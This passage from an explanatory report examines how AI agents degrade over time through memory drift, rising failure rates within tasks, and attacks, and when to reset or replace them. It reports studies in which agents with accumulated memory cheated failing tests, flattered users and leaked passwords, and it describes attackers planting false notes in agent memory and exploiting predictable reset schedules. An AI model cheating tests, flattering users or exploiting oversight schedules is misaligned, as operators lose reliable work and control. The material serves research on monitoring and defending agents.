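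| Memory system | What it does | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every exchange and searches them | 0% | 37 | 54% | No model to replace |
| MemoryOS | Sorts exchanges into pages, topics and a user profile | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0 |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short items and searches them | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0 |
| Self-managed | Edits a notebook after each session | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
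| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

No system did best on all four measures. Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but old versions stay in the store and compete with the current one. The consolidating system tracks the latest version of a fact well but loses nearly all facts the user states only once. It answered only about half the questions about those facts correctly at session 8, so not all of the loss is due to ageing. By session 50 it answered 2% correctly.

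A stronger model improves only the steps it carries out. With the whole history in context, gpt-4o-mini answered 8% of the questions correctly at session 50, while gpt-6-luna answered 94%. With Naive RAG, the same change of model raised accuracy only from 58% to 62%, because the model can read only what the search retrieves.

Some questions remained hard even for a strong model with the full history. When a value had gone through six versions, gpt-6-luna counted them correctly 92% of the time. With 30 versions, it counted correctly only 6% of the time, although it still gave the current value correctly 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such counts explicitly and updating them after each session.

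To locate a failure, they asked the same question under three conditions. Let a₁ be the system's normal accuracy, a₂ its accuracy when a perfect search supplies the relevant items from its own store, and a₃ its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages of the original conversations. The error then splits into three parts:

1 − a₁ = (a₂ − a₁) + (a₃ − a₂) + (1 − a₃).

Memory can fail in retrieval, writing or use. In one case, a user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank, while another person's app worked with StarlingBank. Six of seven systems wrongly named StarlingBank as the user's bank. Three of them recovered with a perfect search, but the other three needed the original conversations because their notes had lost the connection. An operator who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which step to repair.

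Averages can also hide sudden losses. In another case, the Summarize system kept a record of a user's favourite cosmetics brand through session 30. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The system cut text from the end whenever the summary went over its word limit, and by session 35 the brand was gone. The risk of losing it rose with age, but a check at session 30 would have found nothing wrong.

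Many of these faults would go unnoticed in ordinary use. As Naive RAG's accuracy fell, gpt-4o-mini rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave facts about other people. Accuracy was also lower when the researchers requested a task that depended on a fact, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist, than when they asked for the fact directly, and most of the failed replies still looked complete.

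These results don't translate directly into a replacement date. The conversations are synthetic, and the 50-session runs contain as much competing material as the researchers put into 200 sessions. An agent whose material is varied and rarely changes might age much more slowly per session than one that handles hundreds of similar accounts.

### How replacing a model can damage its memory

In the maintenance test, Zhu and colleagues switched the model that updated the memory at session 30. They carried the memory over unchanged and kept the same model for answering questions. They then compared the facts left at session 50 with those in a parallel run that had kept the old updating model.

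The losses in the table followed a switch from gpt-6-luna to the older gpt-4o-mini, but an upgrade can lose facts too. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, the Summarize system lost an extra 22% of its facts and the consolidating system an extra 64%. The newer model was worse at this job. With Haiku 5.5 throughout, the consolidating system lost 88% of its facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. By contrast, replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-6-luna saved 21% of the facts in the self-managed notebook.

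Systems that search a store of separate items changed by at most 3 percentage points after a replacement. The consolidating system also changed little (−1 in the table), but that was because it lost almost everything even without a replacement, so a worse model could add little to the loss. Results also varied widely between histories. For the Summarize system, the extra loss averaged 24 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 50.

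A scheduled model replacement can therefore cause faults as well as prevent them. These losses happen as the new model rewrites the memory over later sessions, so an operator could test for them before the replacement by letting the new model update a copy of the memory. Zhu and colleagues leave other maintenance events, such as clearing a memory or moving it to another system, to future work.

### Whether accumulated memory changes an agent's conduct

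AgingBench measures factual reliability, including errors of competence such as forgetting a cosmetics brand. It doesn't test whether agents' aims change as their memory grows. Lost facts can still cause unsafe actions. If the refund agent's summary drops the rule that large claims need approval, the agent may pay those claims without it, even if it has no tendency to evade its operators.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether ordinary memory, with no attacker, makes agents break rules more often. They first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then nearing collapse. Violations accumulated over the months, but they also did so for an agent with no memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive. An operator looking only at the first agent's record could have mistaken a change in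 its work for ageing.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of it after different numbers of interactions and gave the agent the same test requests with each copy. They counted a violation against the memory only if the agent broke a rule with memory but not without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory. Across eight memory designs and three office settings, the rate of these violations tended to rise as the memory grew. Shuffling the interactions suggested that the memory's content mattered more than its order.

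The violations were mostly leaks and mistakes. In one example, a summary combined one employee's £15,000 severance payment with another's £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. In a separate test, agents with access to a user's files became more likely to expose passwords as they accumulated routine notes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think the growing memory diluted the safety instructions and made handling credentials seem normal. They warn that rates measured on requests chosen for having previously caused violations do not show how common such failures are in deployment.

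Wiping the memory would by definition bring this memory-induced rate back to zero, but it would not prevent the violations that an agent also commits without memory. A less drastic remedy is to check what the agent retrieves before it replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built monitors that caught 97% and 98% of the memory-induced violations on held-out test requests. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can drop the suspect items or answer that request without memory. The catch rates don't account for false alarms, which would deprive the agent of useful notes.

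Of the available evidence, *The Memory Trap* (2026) comes closest to showing a change of aims. It compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memories of harmless interactions. One test used coding tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With notes from earlier sessions, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poems 21% of the time without memories and 55% of the time with memories of users seeking emotional support. Because the memories came from harmless interactions, a filter for malicious content would not have caught them.

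*PersistBench* (2026) also found that models often misuse long-term memories. The median failure rate was 97.8% in scenarios that tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 53% in scenarios that tested whether information from one area of a user's life leaked into another. The leakage scenarios were chosen to be difficult.

Neither set of figures shows how the risk changes with age. A bad note could have its full effect in the next session and be no more harmful a hundred sessions later. The failure rate would then jump once instead of climbing with age, and the operator would need to know how often such notes arise.

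The estimate that an agent's behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions is a poor basis for a term limit. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes it to simulations by Lam and colleagues and calls it an order-of-magnitude estimate that may not match real deployments. But Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, present their framework as a conceptual architecture supported by formal analysis and don't list a simulation among their contributions. Even if Chu's attribution is correct, the figure describes simulated agents.

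### Systems whose weights change in use

A model could also learn from its users by updating its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety tests would then go out of date. Evaluators normally test a fixed model, and users receive the same model. If it keeps learning after release, its weights in month six will differ from those of the model that passed the tests.

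The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant could learn to refuse less often without anyone attacking it. According to the article, frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale.

Experiments with further training show that the mechanism is plausible. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that training a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 7,473 maths problems and their solutions cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 60.6% to 16.2%. The share fell less, from 67.7% to 34.2%, for a version whose earlier safety training used a method called NEST. The maths problems were unrelated to harmful requests, so the drop in refusals was a side effect of learning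 something else.

The model in this study learned from a fixed set of problems, not from live users. The figures compare safety only before and after training, so they can't show whether it declined steadily or mostly in the first few updates. For a system that learns in deployment, the relevant age would be the number and content of its updates, so two copies released on the same day could age very differently.

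*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of certification the main drawback of learning in deployment. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to the exact weights of the released model. Restoring those weights would be a full renewal, since a digital copy is identical to the original. The old evaluations would then apply again, but the operator would lose everything useful the model had learned since release.

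The Oxford Martin article suggests measuring how much a model has changed since it was evaluated and retesting it if the change is too large. Re-evaluation would then depend on the model's condition instead of its age. The article also proposes separating the parts of a model responsible for safety from the parts that learn, but says none of its proposals is fully developed.

### What each reset loses

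| Reset | What it removes | What it loses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | All notes, true and false | Preferences, corrections and unfinished work | Weights and any flaws in them |
| Restore an earlier copy of the memory | Everything written since the copy | Later facts and corrections | Older errors, and facts that have since changed |
| Replace the model and keep the memory | The old model's dispositions | Possibly facts, as the new model rewrites the memory | Errors in the notes |
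| Restore the released weights | Everything the weights learned in use | Useful learning | Saved notes and flaws present at release |

A wipe removes every false note, including those nobody has found. But it can return the agent to an early period of frequent failures, in which it repeats mistakes that users had already corrected. One AgingBench notebook came close to a wipe after session 24, when gpt-4o-mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept only five. At first it said it didn't know the user's favourite cosmetics brand. From session 35 it named brands that other people liked, because the later sessions mentioned only those. An agent that has lost its memory may therefore give wrong answers instead of asking the user again.

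Restoring an earlier copy preserves more, but the operator has to choose a copy from before the fault began. The refund agent saved its false note about large claims in session 10, and the auditor noticed the fraud in session 55. A copy from session 50 would bring the note back. If the operator knew only that the fault had begun during those 55 sessions, with each equally likely, a copy from session 20 would have a 36% chance of containing it. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but it discards more good notes and brings back more outdated facts. For example, if the company had lowered its refund limit in session 30, an agent restored from session 20 might apply the old limit.

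Replacing the model while keeping the memory can remove a flaw in the old weights, but the false note about large claims would stay. The new model might handle the note better or worse. In the earlier trading experiments, many newer models continued the drift they found in an older model's transcript, which is a reason for caution.

Operators can also reset individual items. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence", with explicit controls on what an agent writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes. But deleting a source does not remove what the agent has derived from it. In the severance example, deleting the two original emails would leave the misleading summary in place.

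Lam and colleagues' framework gives each item its own age limit. It scores an item's relevance as

w = exp[−(Δτ/η)^κ],

where Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the item, η sets how quickly relevance fades and κ sets the shape of the curve. This is the Weibull survival function with different letters. When the score falls below a threshold, the system deletes or archives the item. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, this happens after 69 days without use.

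The clock measures how long a note has gone unused, not whether it is wrong. A false note that the refund agent uses every week would never expire, and a correct rule about a type of claim that arrives once a quarter would expire before the agent needed it. An operator could exempt safety rules from the limit and give other notes a fixed expiry date, regardless of how often the agent uses them.

An operator that has kept the original conversations can also rebuild the memory from them. In AgingBench, gpt-6-luna almost always answered correctly when it received the relevant original passages, even at session 50. Rebuilding could therefore recover facts that earlier summaries had dropped. It would also bring back any false statements in the conversations, so the operator would have to remove those first.

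## Whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task

An operator deciding whether to replace an agent partway through a long task needs to know how the agent's failure rate changes during the task. The most direct studies of this use data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives AI agents tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier, and an automatic scorer records whether each attempt succeeds. It also times skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

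METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work independently. "Age" in these data therefore means the time a person would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent takes.

### From a constant rate to a falling one

A very simple model fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR uses, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, so its success rate is

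S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

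Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on over 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter, k, is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. The following month, Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He gave up the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on.

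If the failure rate fell during a single task, scheduled replacement would do harm. With k = 0.6, the failure rate one minute into a task is about five times the rate after an hour. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon is working on a two-hour task, and the operator can replace it halfway with a fresh agent, which would start again at the high early rate.

| Shape within the task | One agent completes the task | Two agents complete it, one hour each |
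|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 (falling rate) | 35% | 25% |
| k = 1 (constant rate) | 25% | 25% |
| k = 2 (rising rate) | 6% | 25% |

The early part of the curve matters most for this comparison because the fresh agent would be working there, but the data are least informative about that part. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

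### Why mixed tasks can imitate a falling rate

METR does not record when during a task an agent fails. Its success curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder per minute than others.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and it is given 1,000 long tasks of each kind. In the first minute it fails 10 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, so the combined failure rate is 5.5%. After 30 minutes it is still working on about 740 easy tasks but only 42 hard ones. In the next minute it fails about 12 of these 782, a rate of 1.5%. The combined rate has fallen by almost three-quarters because most of the hard tasks have already failed, although the rate for each kind of task never changed.

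The same thing happens if every task has a fixed length, as METR's do, and half the tasks of each length are hard. The agent then completes 39% of 30-minute tasks and 27% of 60-minute tasks. Someone who assumed that all tasks were equally hard would expect a constant failure rate to give 15% at 60 minutes, and would wrongly conclude from the 27% that the agent fails less often in the second half hour.

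Reliability engineers call a group of units with different failure rates a mixed population. The classic example comes from Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000), a reprint of a 1963 paper on the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled failure times seemed to show a falling failure rate, but each aircraft had its own constant rate.

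The effect of replacing an agent depends on whether agents differ in reliability or tasks differ in difficulty. If some agents were more reliable than others, those that had not yet failed would mostly be the reliable ones, and replacing them with untested agents would cause more failures. If only the tasks differ, a new agent that takes over a task will fail at the same rate as the old one, so replacement neither helps nor harms. Copies of one model working on METR's tasks are closer to the second case.

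Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that every task could have a constant failure rate even if the aggregate did not show one. He does not return to it in his later post.

METR's tasks do seem to vary considerably in this way. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's published 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten because METR doesn't model the variation in difficulty. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily on either side of that range. If this pattern reflected the failure rate during a task, agents would hardly ever fail between minute 2 and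 minute 30. It seems more likely that METR's two-minute and half-hour tasks happen to be about equally hard for AI.

The human times also have problems. METR typically has about four people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement of this kind for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

### What repeated runs can show

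Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of the kind METR uses can rule out a rising rate, however precisely METR measures it. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/T₅₀)ᵇ],

where b sets how steeply success falls with length. Zhao assumes that the agent completes a given task with probability

p = exp[−Z·(t/s)ᵏ],

where Z is the difficulty of that task, s is a scale, and k is the shape of the failure rate within tasks. If Z can vary freely from task to task, any k greater than or equal to b can produce the same curve. A curve with b = 0.8, for instance, is equally compatible with a slightly falling rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 2). The same holds for Weibull curves, so a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the true shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but different failure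 rates, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. If two runs are independent, they both succeed with probability

p² = exp[−2Z·(t/s)ᵏ] = exp[−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)ᵏ].

If an agent's time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the probability that it succeeds in two independent runs of a task equals the probability that it succeeds in one run of an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. When the failure rate is constant, the factor is 2, because doing a task twice is as risky as doing one that lasts twice as long. When the rate rises during a task, the double-length task is riskier than two runs of the original, so the factor is below 2. When the rate falls, the factor is above 2.

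The method gives the right answer in the example with easy and hard tasks. The chance that two runs of the same 30-minute task both succeed is 27%, the same as the chance that a single run succeeds at 60 minutes. The factor is exactly 2, so the failure rate within each task is constant, even though the success curve suggests that it falls.

METR has published the results of individual runs in two releases, with 170 and 228 tasks. Zhao used these results to estimate 1/k for each model, with a 95% confidence interval. An interval entirely below 1 indicates a rising failure rate, and one entirely above 1 indicates a falling rate. The table covers frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

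| Runs compared | Older release: intervals indicating a rising rate | Newer release: intervals indicating a rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed by people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Zhao analysed the data in several hundred combinations of model and method. In the analyses used as formal evidence, no interval indicated a falling rate. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling rate rather than evidence against one.

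Runs that METR launched together may share a fault, such as a server problem. Shared faults make runs agree more often, which would look like a rising failure rate under this method. Zhao therefore grouped runs by start time and compared only runs from different groups. For GPT-5 in the older release, this gave a 1/k of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. This means two runs both succeeded about as often as a single run on a task 1.23 times as long. If the failure rate were constant, the single run's task would have to be twice as long.

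The result for tasks timed by people seriously weakens the evidence that agents' failure rates rise during a task. A real rise should still be visible when tasks with METR's estimated times are left out, but in the newer release it was not visible for any of the ten frontier models. It was not visible in the tasks with estimated times alone either. Smaller samples make the intervals wider, but the median estimate of 1/k across all the models Zhao could test in that release also changed, from 0.66 with every task to 0.78 with human-timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated times. Errors in the human times or differences between the two groups of tasks could explain this, but Zhao could not tell which.

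Even where the intervals indicate a rising rate, agents may not be deteriorating during a task. Zhao must assume that a task a person finishes in an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to test this assumption. The estimated rate would also rise if four-hour tasks were simply more than four times as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks.

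Zhao also assumes that task difficulty varies equally at every task length. If longer tasks instead more often require a skill the agent lacks, the agent would fail some tasks on every run and complete others on every run, and the method would report an extremely steep rise in the failure rate. Zhao cites some evidence for this from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Replacing the agent would not help with tasks that require the missing skill, because a fresh copy would lack it too.

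The study is a single-author preprint. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that Zhao checked the proofs and results. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent replication. This evidence undermines the claim that replacement would do harm, but it is far from enough to show that replacement would help.

### Experiments that vary the length of the task

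Researchers can avoid some of these problems by lengthening a simple task one step at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B answering without step-by-step reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

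Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This doesn't establish the rising failure rate that the replacement rule requires, because Sinha and colleagues scored every turn, including those after the model had already made a mistake. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

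When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, even for larger models. A failure rate describes an agent that has not yet failed, so the run with a fully correct history is the one that measures it. For the largest models, the failure rate on this task therefore stayed close to zero for 100 turns, and accuracy began to fall only after a first mistake.

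This resembles the software that degrades before it crashes. A restart can help if it removes the wrong answers before they lead to more. Sinha and colleagues tested something similar by letting one model, Gemma3 12B, see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it stayed accurate. The limit suits a running total, because each new total depends only on the last one. In a task where step 90 depends on step 10, the same limit would remove information the model needs.

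Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. However, some reasoning models continued the drift they inherited in the trading simulation, so reasoning may protect against copying wrong sums but not against other patterns in the context.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a benchmark of general assistant tasks), 33% on an online shopping benchmark, and 48% on a simulated household benchmark. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

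### A failure rate measured step by step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the failure rate separately for each kind of error. Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to copy a code, add two numbers, keep count of the records and flag any code it had seen before.

Over 20 runs, the model's failure rate differed for each kind of work. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for copying codes and adding numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although Serval's analysis can't rule out a moderate increase. Its failure rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. A replication on a second machine gave almost the same result.

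But the steps had also become harder, because a code can reappear 300 steps after its first use only late in the run. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so its memory for recent codes had not declined. False alarms did increase sharply, from 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half to 39 of 3,740 in the second. Serval's design can't separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the growing number of codes to remember.

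A restart at step 200 would give the model fewer old codes to confuse with new ones, but the model could no longer recognise any code from the first half. The refund agent would have the same problem if it had to notice that a customer had already claimed for the same order. The operator could give it a list of earlier claims, but the list might cause other errors. When Serval preceded every step with a list of the codes already seen, the rate of first recognition errors on one machine fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, but the model then lost count in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text inserted before each step had the same effect on the count.

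Serval also tested a repair that keeps the context. Around step 100, the researcher added 10 to the count in the model's previous answer. Without reminders, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct count before each later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run. An operator who keeps an accurate record outside the model may be able to correct this kind of error without replacing the agent. However, the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and an operator of a real agent would rarely have such a program.

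### How far the step counts support ageing

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the broadest claim of these experiments, that failure accelerates during a run. Mittal tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on synthetic tasks of different lengths and analysed 10,664 runs. The claim is based on the long runs, where average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

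This comparison includes steps taken after the first error, so it doesn't show a rising failure rate. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step and gets every later step wrong. In a 30-step run, its average accuracy would fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten, although its failure rate never changed. Mittal also finds that agents rarely recover after an error, which produces this kind of decline.

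Some of the study's other numbers are inconsistent. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks, but a constant rate of 0.61 would give only about 2% (0.61⁸). It also projects 24% for 100-step tasks, where the same constant rate would give almost zero.

In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. The results are more useful because a 16-step task was the same kind of work as an eight-step task, only longer. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. With a constant failure rate, 13% at 16 steps would imply 36% at eight. A mix of easy and hard chains can't explain the difference, because it would make the combined failure rate fall during the task. The success rates of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B also fell more steeply between eight and 16 steps than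 a constant failure rate would imply.

This is some of the better evidence that the failure rate rises within a task, but it comes from older models and apparently few attempts, since the percentages look like fractions with a denominator of 15. Results for weaker models were erratic. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen, which suggests either a lot of noise or a quirk in the task.

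Mittal also found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when the agent saw only a shortened history, the opposite of the result for running totals. Mittal explains that the agent loses its own earlier reasoning, which later steps depend on. An operator therefore can't assume that clearing the context will reset the failure rate to its early value. If the agent needs what was cleared, restarting could make the next step more likely to fail than continuing would.

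### Failed tasks and misaligned acts

All these experiments count failures to complete a task correctly. Serval says the ledger test does not measure intent or goals, and METR's automatic scorer doesn't either. An agent that gets stuck on a programming problem has failed, but it isn't misaligned. If it gets past a security restriction to finish the problem, that may count as a success.

The two rates could move in opposite directions. If agents became more willing to pass automatic tests by cheating as a run went on, a scorer that relied on those tests would record a falling failure rate while misaligned acts became more common.

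An experimenter could measure the effect of replacement by copying a run at a fixed step. In half the copies, the old instance would continue, and in the other half, a fresh instance would take over the same unfinished task with the same permissions. Comparing the number of misaligned acts in the two halves would show whether replacement reduces them, even if nobody knew whether the failure rate rises or falls during the task. The count would have to include misaligned acts that helped the agent succeed, which an automatic scorer of finished work would miss.

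## Exposure to adversaries over time

Nobody in those experiments was trying to make the agents fail. But some of a refund agent's customers profit by misleading it, and it may become easier to mislead the longer it stays in service.

A fraudster might get the agent to save a false note, which stays in its memory until the operator removes it or resets the memory. Fraudsters might also gradually discover which requests the model handles badly. Because the model's weights don't change, a memory reset doesn't fix these weaknesses, and fraudsters can keep exploiting them unless the operator updates the safeguards around the model.

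### Attacks at a steady rate

An agent can also accumulate mistakes without becoming easier to fool. If every fraudulent request has the same small chance of success, a year-old agent is more likely than a new one to have been fooled at some point, but no more likely to be fooled tomorrow.

A new agent would also face any increase in attempts, since the fraudsters want the company's money and don't care which copy of the agent pays it out. Scheduled replacement can therefore only cut short the lasting effects of a successful attempt, such as a false note.

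### A game of silent takeover

*FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models lasting attacks as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. Takeovers are silent, so a player finds out who held the resource only by moving. If the player already held it, the move was wasted. With the refund agent, the attacker moves by planting a false note and the company moves by resetting the memory.

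Each player's payoff is

(share of time in control) − (cost of a move) × (moves per day).

Let R be the cost of a reset to the defender and A the cost of an attack to the attacker, both measured in days of control. If A is 10, one attack costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth to him.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues explain in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that the defender's best reply to an attacker who moves at random with a constant rate is to reset at regular intervals. When successful attacks are rare, the attacker's expected time in control of the resource grows with the square of the interval, because a longer interval makes an attack more likely and also lets it last longer. Two intervals of 10 days give 10² + 10² = 200, while intervals of 5 and 15 days give 5² + 15² = 250. The uneven schedule therefore gives the attacker 25% more time with the same number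 of resets.

If attacks arrive at rate λ, the best interval is about √(2R/λ), which is the undetected-fault formula in different units. Resetting is not worthwhile if attacks arrive more often than once every R days, because the attacker would retake control too quickly for the benefit of a reset to outweigh the loss it causes.

In another version of the game, both players move at regular intervals and neither can observe the other. The player with the lower cost per move gets a positive payoff, and the other gets zero. With R = 1 and A = 1.5, for example, the defender resets every 3 days and the attacker attacks every 4.5 days. The attacker holds the resource a third of the time, and the value of that time equals the cost of his attacks.

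### Predictable and random schedules

Regular resets do badly against an attacker who learns when the last one happened. The personal assistant ends its session at midnight every night, so somebody who corrupts its context at five past midnight controls it for almost the whole day, and can do the same the next night. In van Dijk and colleagues' model, the defender's share of control falls to almost zero against such an attacker, and the resets still lower the defender's score. A misaligned AI system could also exploit the schedule if it knew the date of its next reset.

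An attacker might learn about a reset by checking whether the agent still acts on the planted note. Thieves can similarly check a stolen password by trying to log in. Bowers and colleagues point out that each check is risky for the thief, because the defender may record failed logins and investigate them.

The remedy is to reset at random times. In the simplest random schedule, a reset is equally likely at every moment, just as a pump that doesn't age is equally likely to fail at every moment. An attacker who knows when the last reset happened therefore can't use that to predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker can do no better than to strike at regular intervals or give up. The defender doesn't have to keep the average interval secret, and for some costs does better if the attacker knows that the schedule is random.

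The table applies their formulas to an attack that takes resources worth ten days of control (A = 10). It gives the share of time the attacker is in control if he chooses the most profitable reply.

| Average time between resets | Fixed schedule, attacker can't observe resets | Fixed schedule, attacker learns reset times | Random schedule, attacker learns reset times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
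| 11 days | 0% | Nearly 100% | 24% |
| 15 days | 0% | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 30 days | 59% | Nearly 100% | 58% |

The zeros show that frequent enough resets make attacking unprofitable. If the attacker can't observe resets, his attack lands halfway through an interval on average, so he gets half an interval of control. He loses money if the interval is shorter than 2A, which means more than 1/(2A) resets per day. If he can strike right after each reset, he gets the whole interval, so the defender has to reset more than 1/A times per day to deter him. In the example, the thresholds are intervals of 20 days and 10 days.

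A random schedule needs an average interval of A or less to deter an informed attacker, so it saves no resets compared with a fixed schedule that is fast enough. A random schedule does better when the defender has overestimated the cost of an attack. If a company resets every 11 days on average when it should reset every 9, it loses almost all control under a fixed schedule but only about a quarter under a random one.

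Purely random intervals are also wasteful, because some resets come soon after the previous one. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues got better results with a fixed wait followed by a random one. With a reset cost of 5 days and an attack cost of 10, purely random resets every 10 days on average deterred the attacker and gave the defender a payoff of 0.50. Waiting 12 days and then a random time averaging about 6 days also deterred the attacker, and raised the payoff to 0.72. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which schedule is best, but a defender can benefit from adding a fixed wait without knowing the answer.

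The deterrence results depend on the attacker's motives and costs. Someone who wants to copy a customer database once doesn't need to stay in control, and someone who attacks for fun may not care about losing money. Deterring an informed attacker also leaves the defender with a payoff of 1 − R/A, which is positive only if a reset costs less than an attack.

Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend changing the costs as well as the schedule. Splitting a secret across several servers raises A because the attacker must break into all of them. Running software on a virtual machine lowers R because the operator can restore this simulated computer from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

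### Why routine password changes fell out of favour

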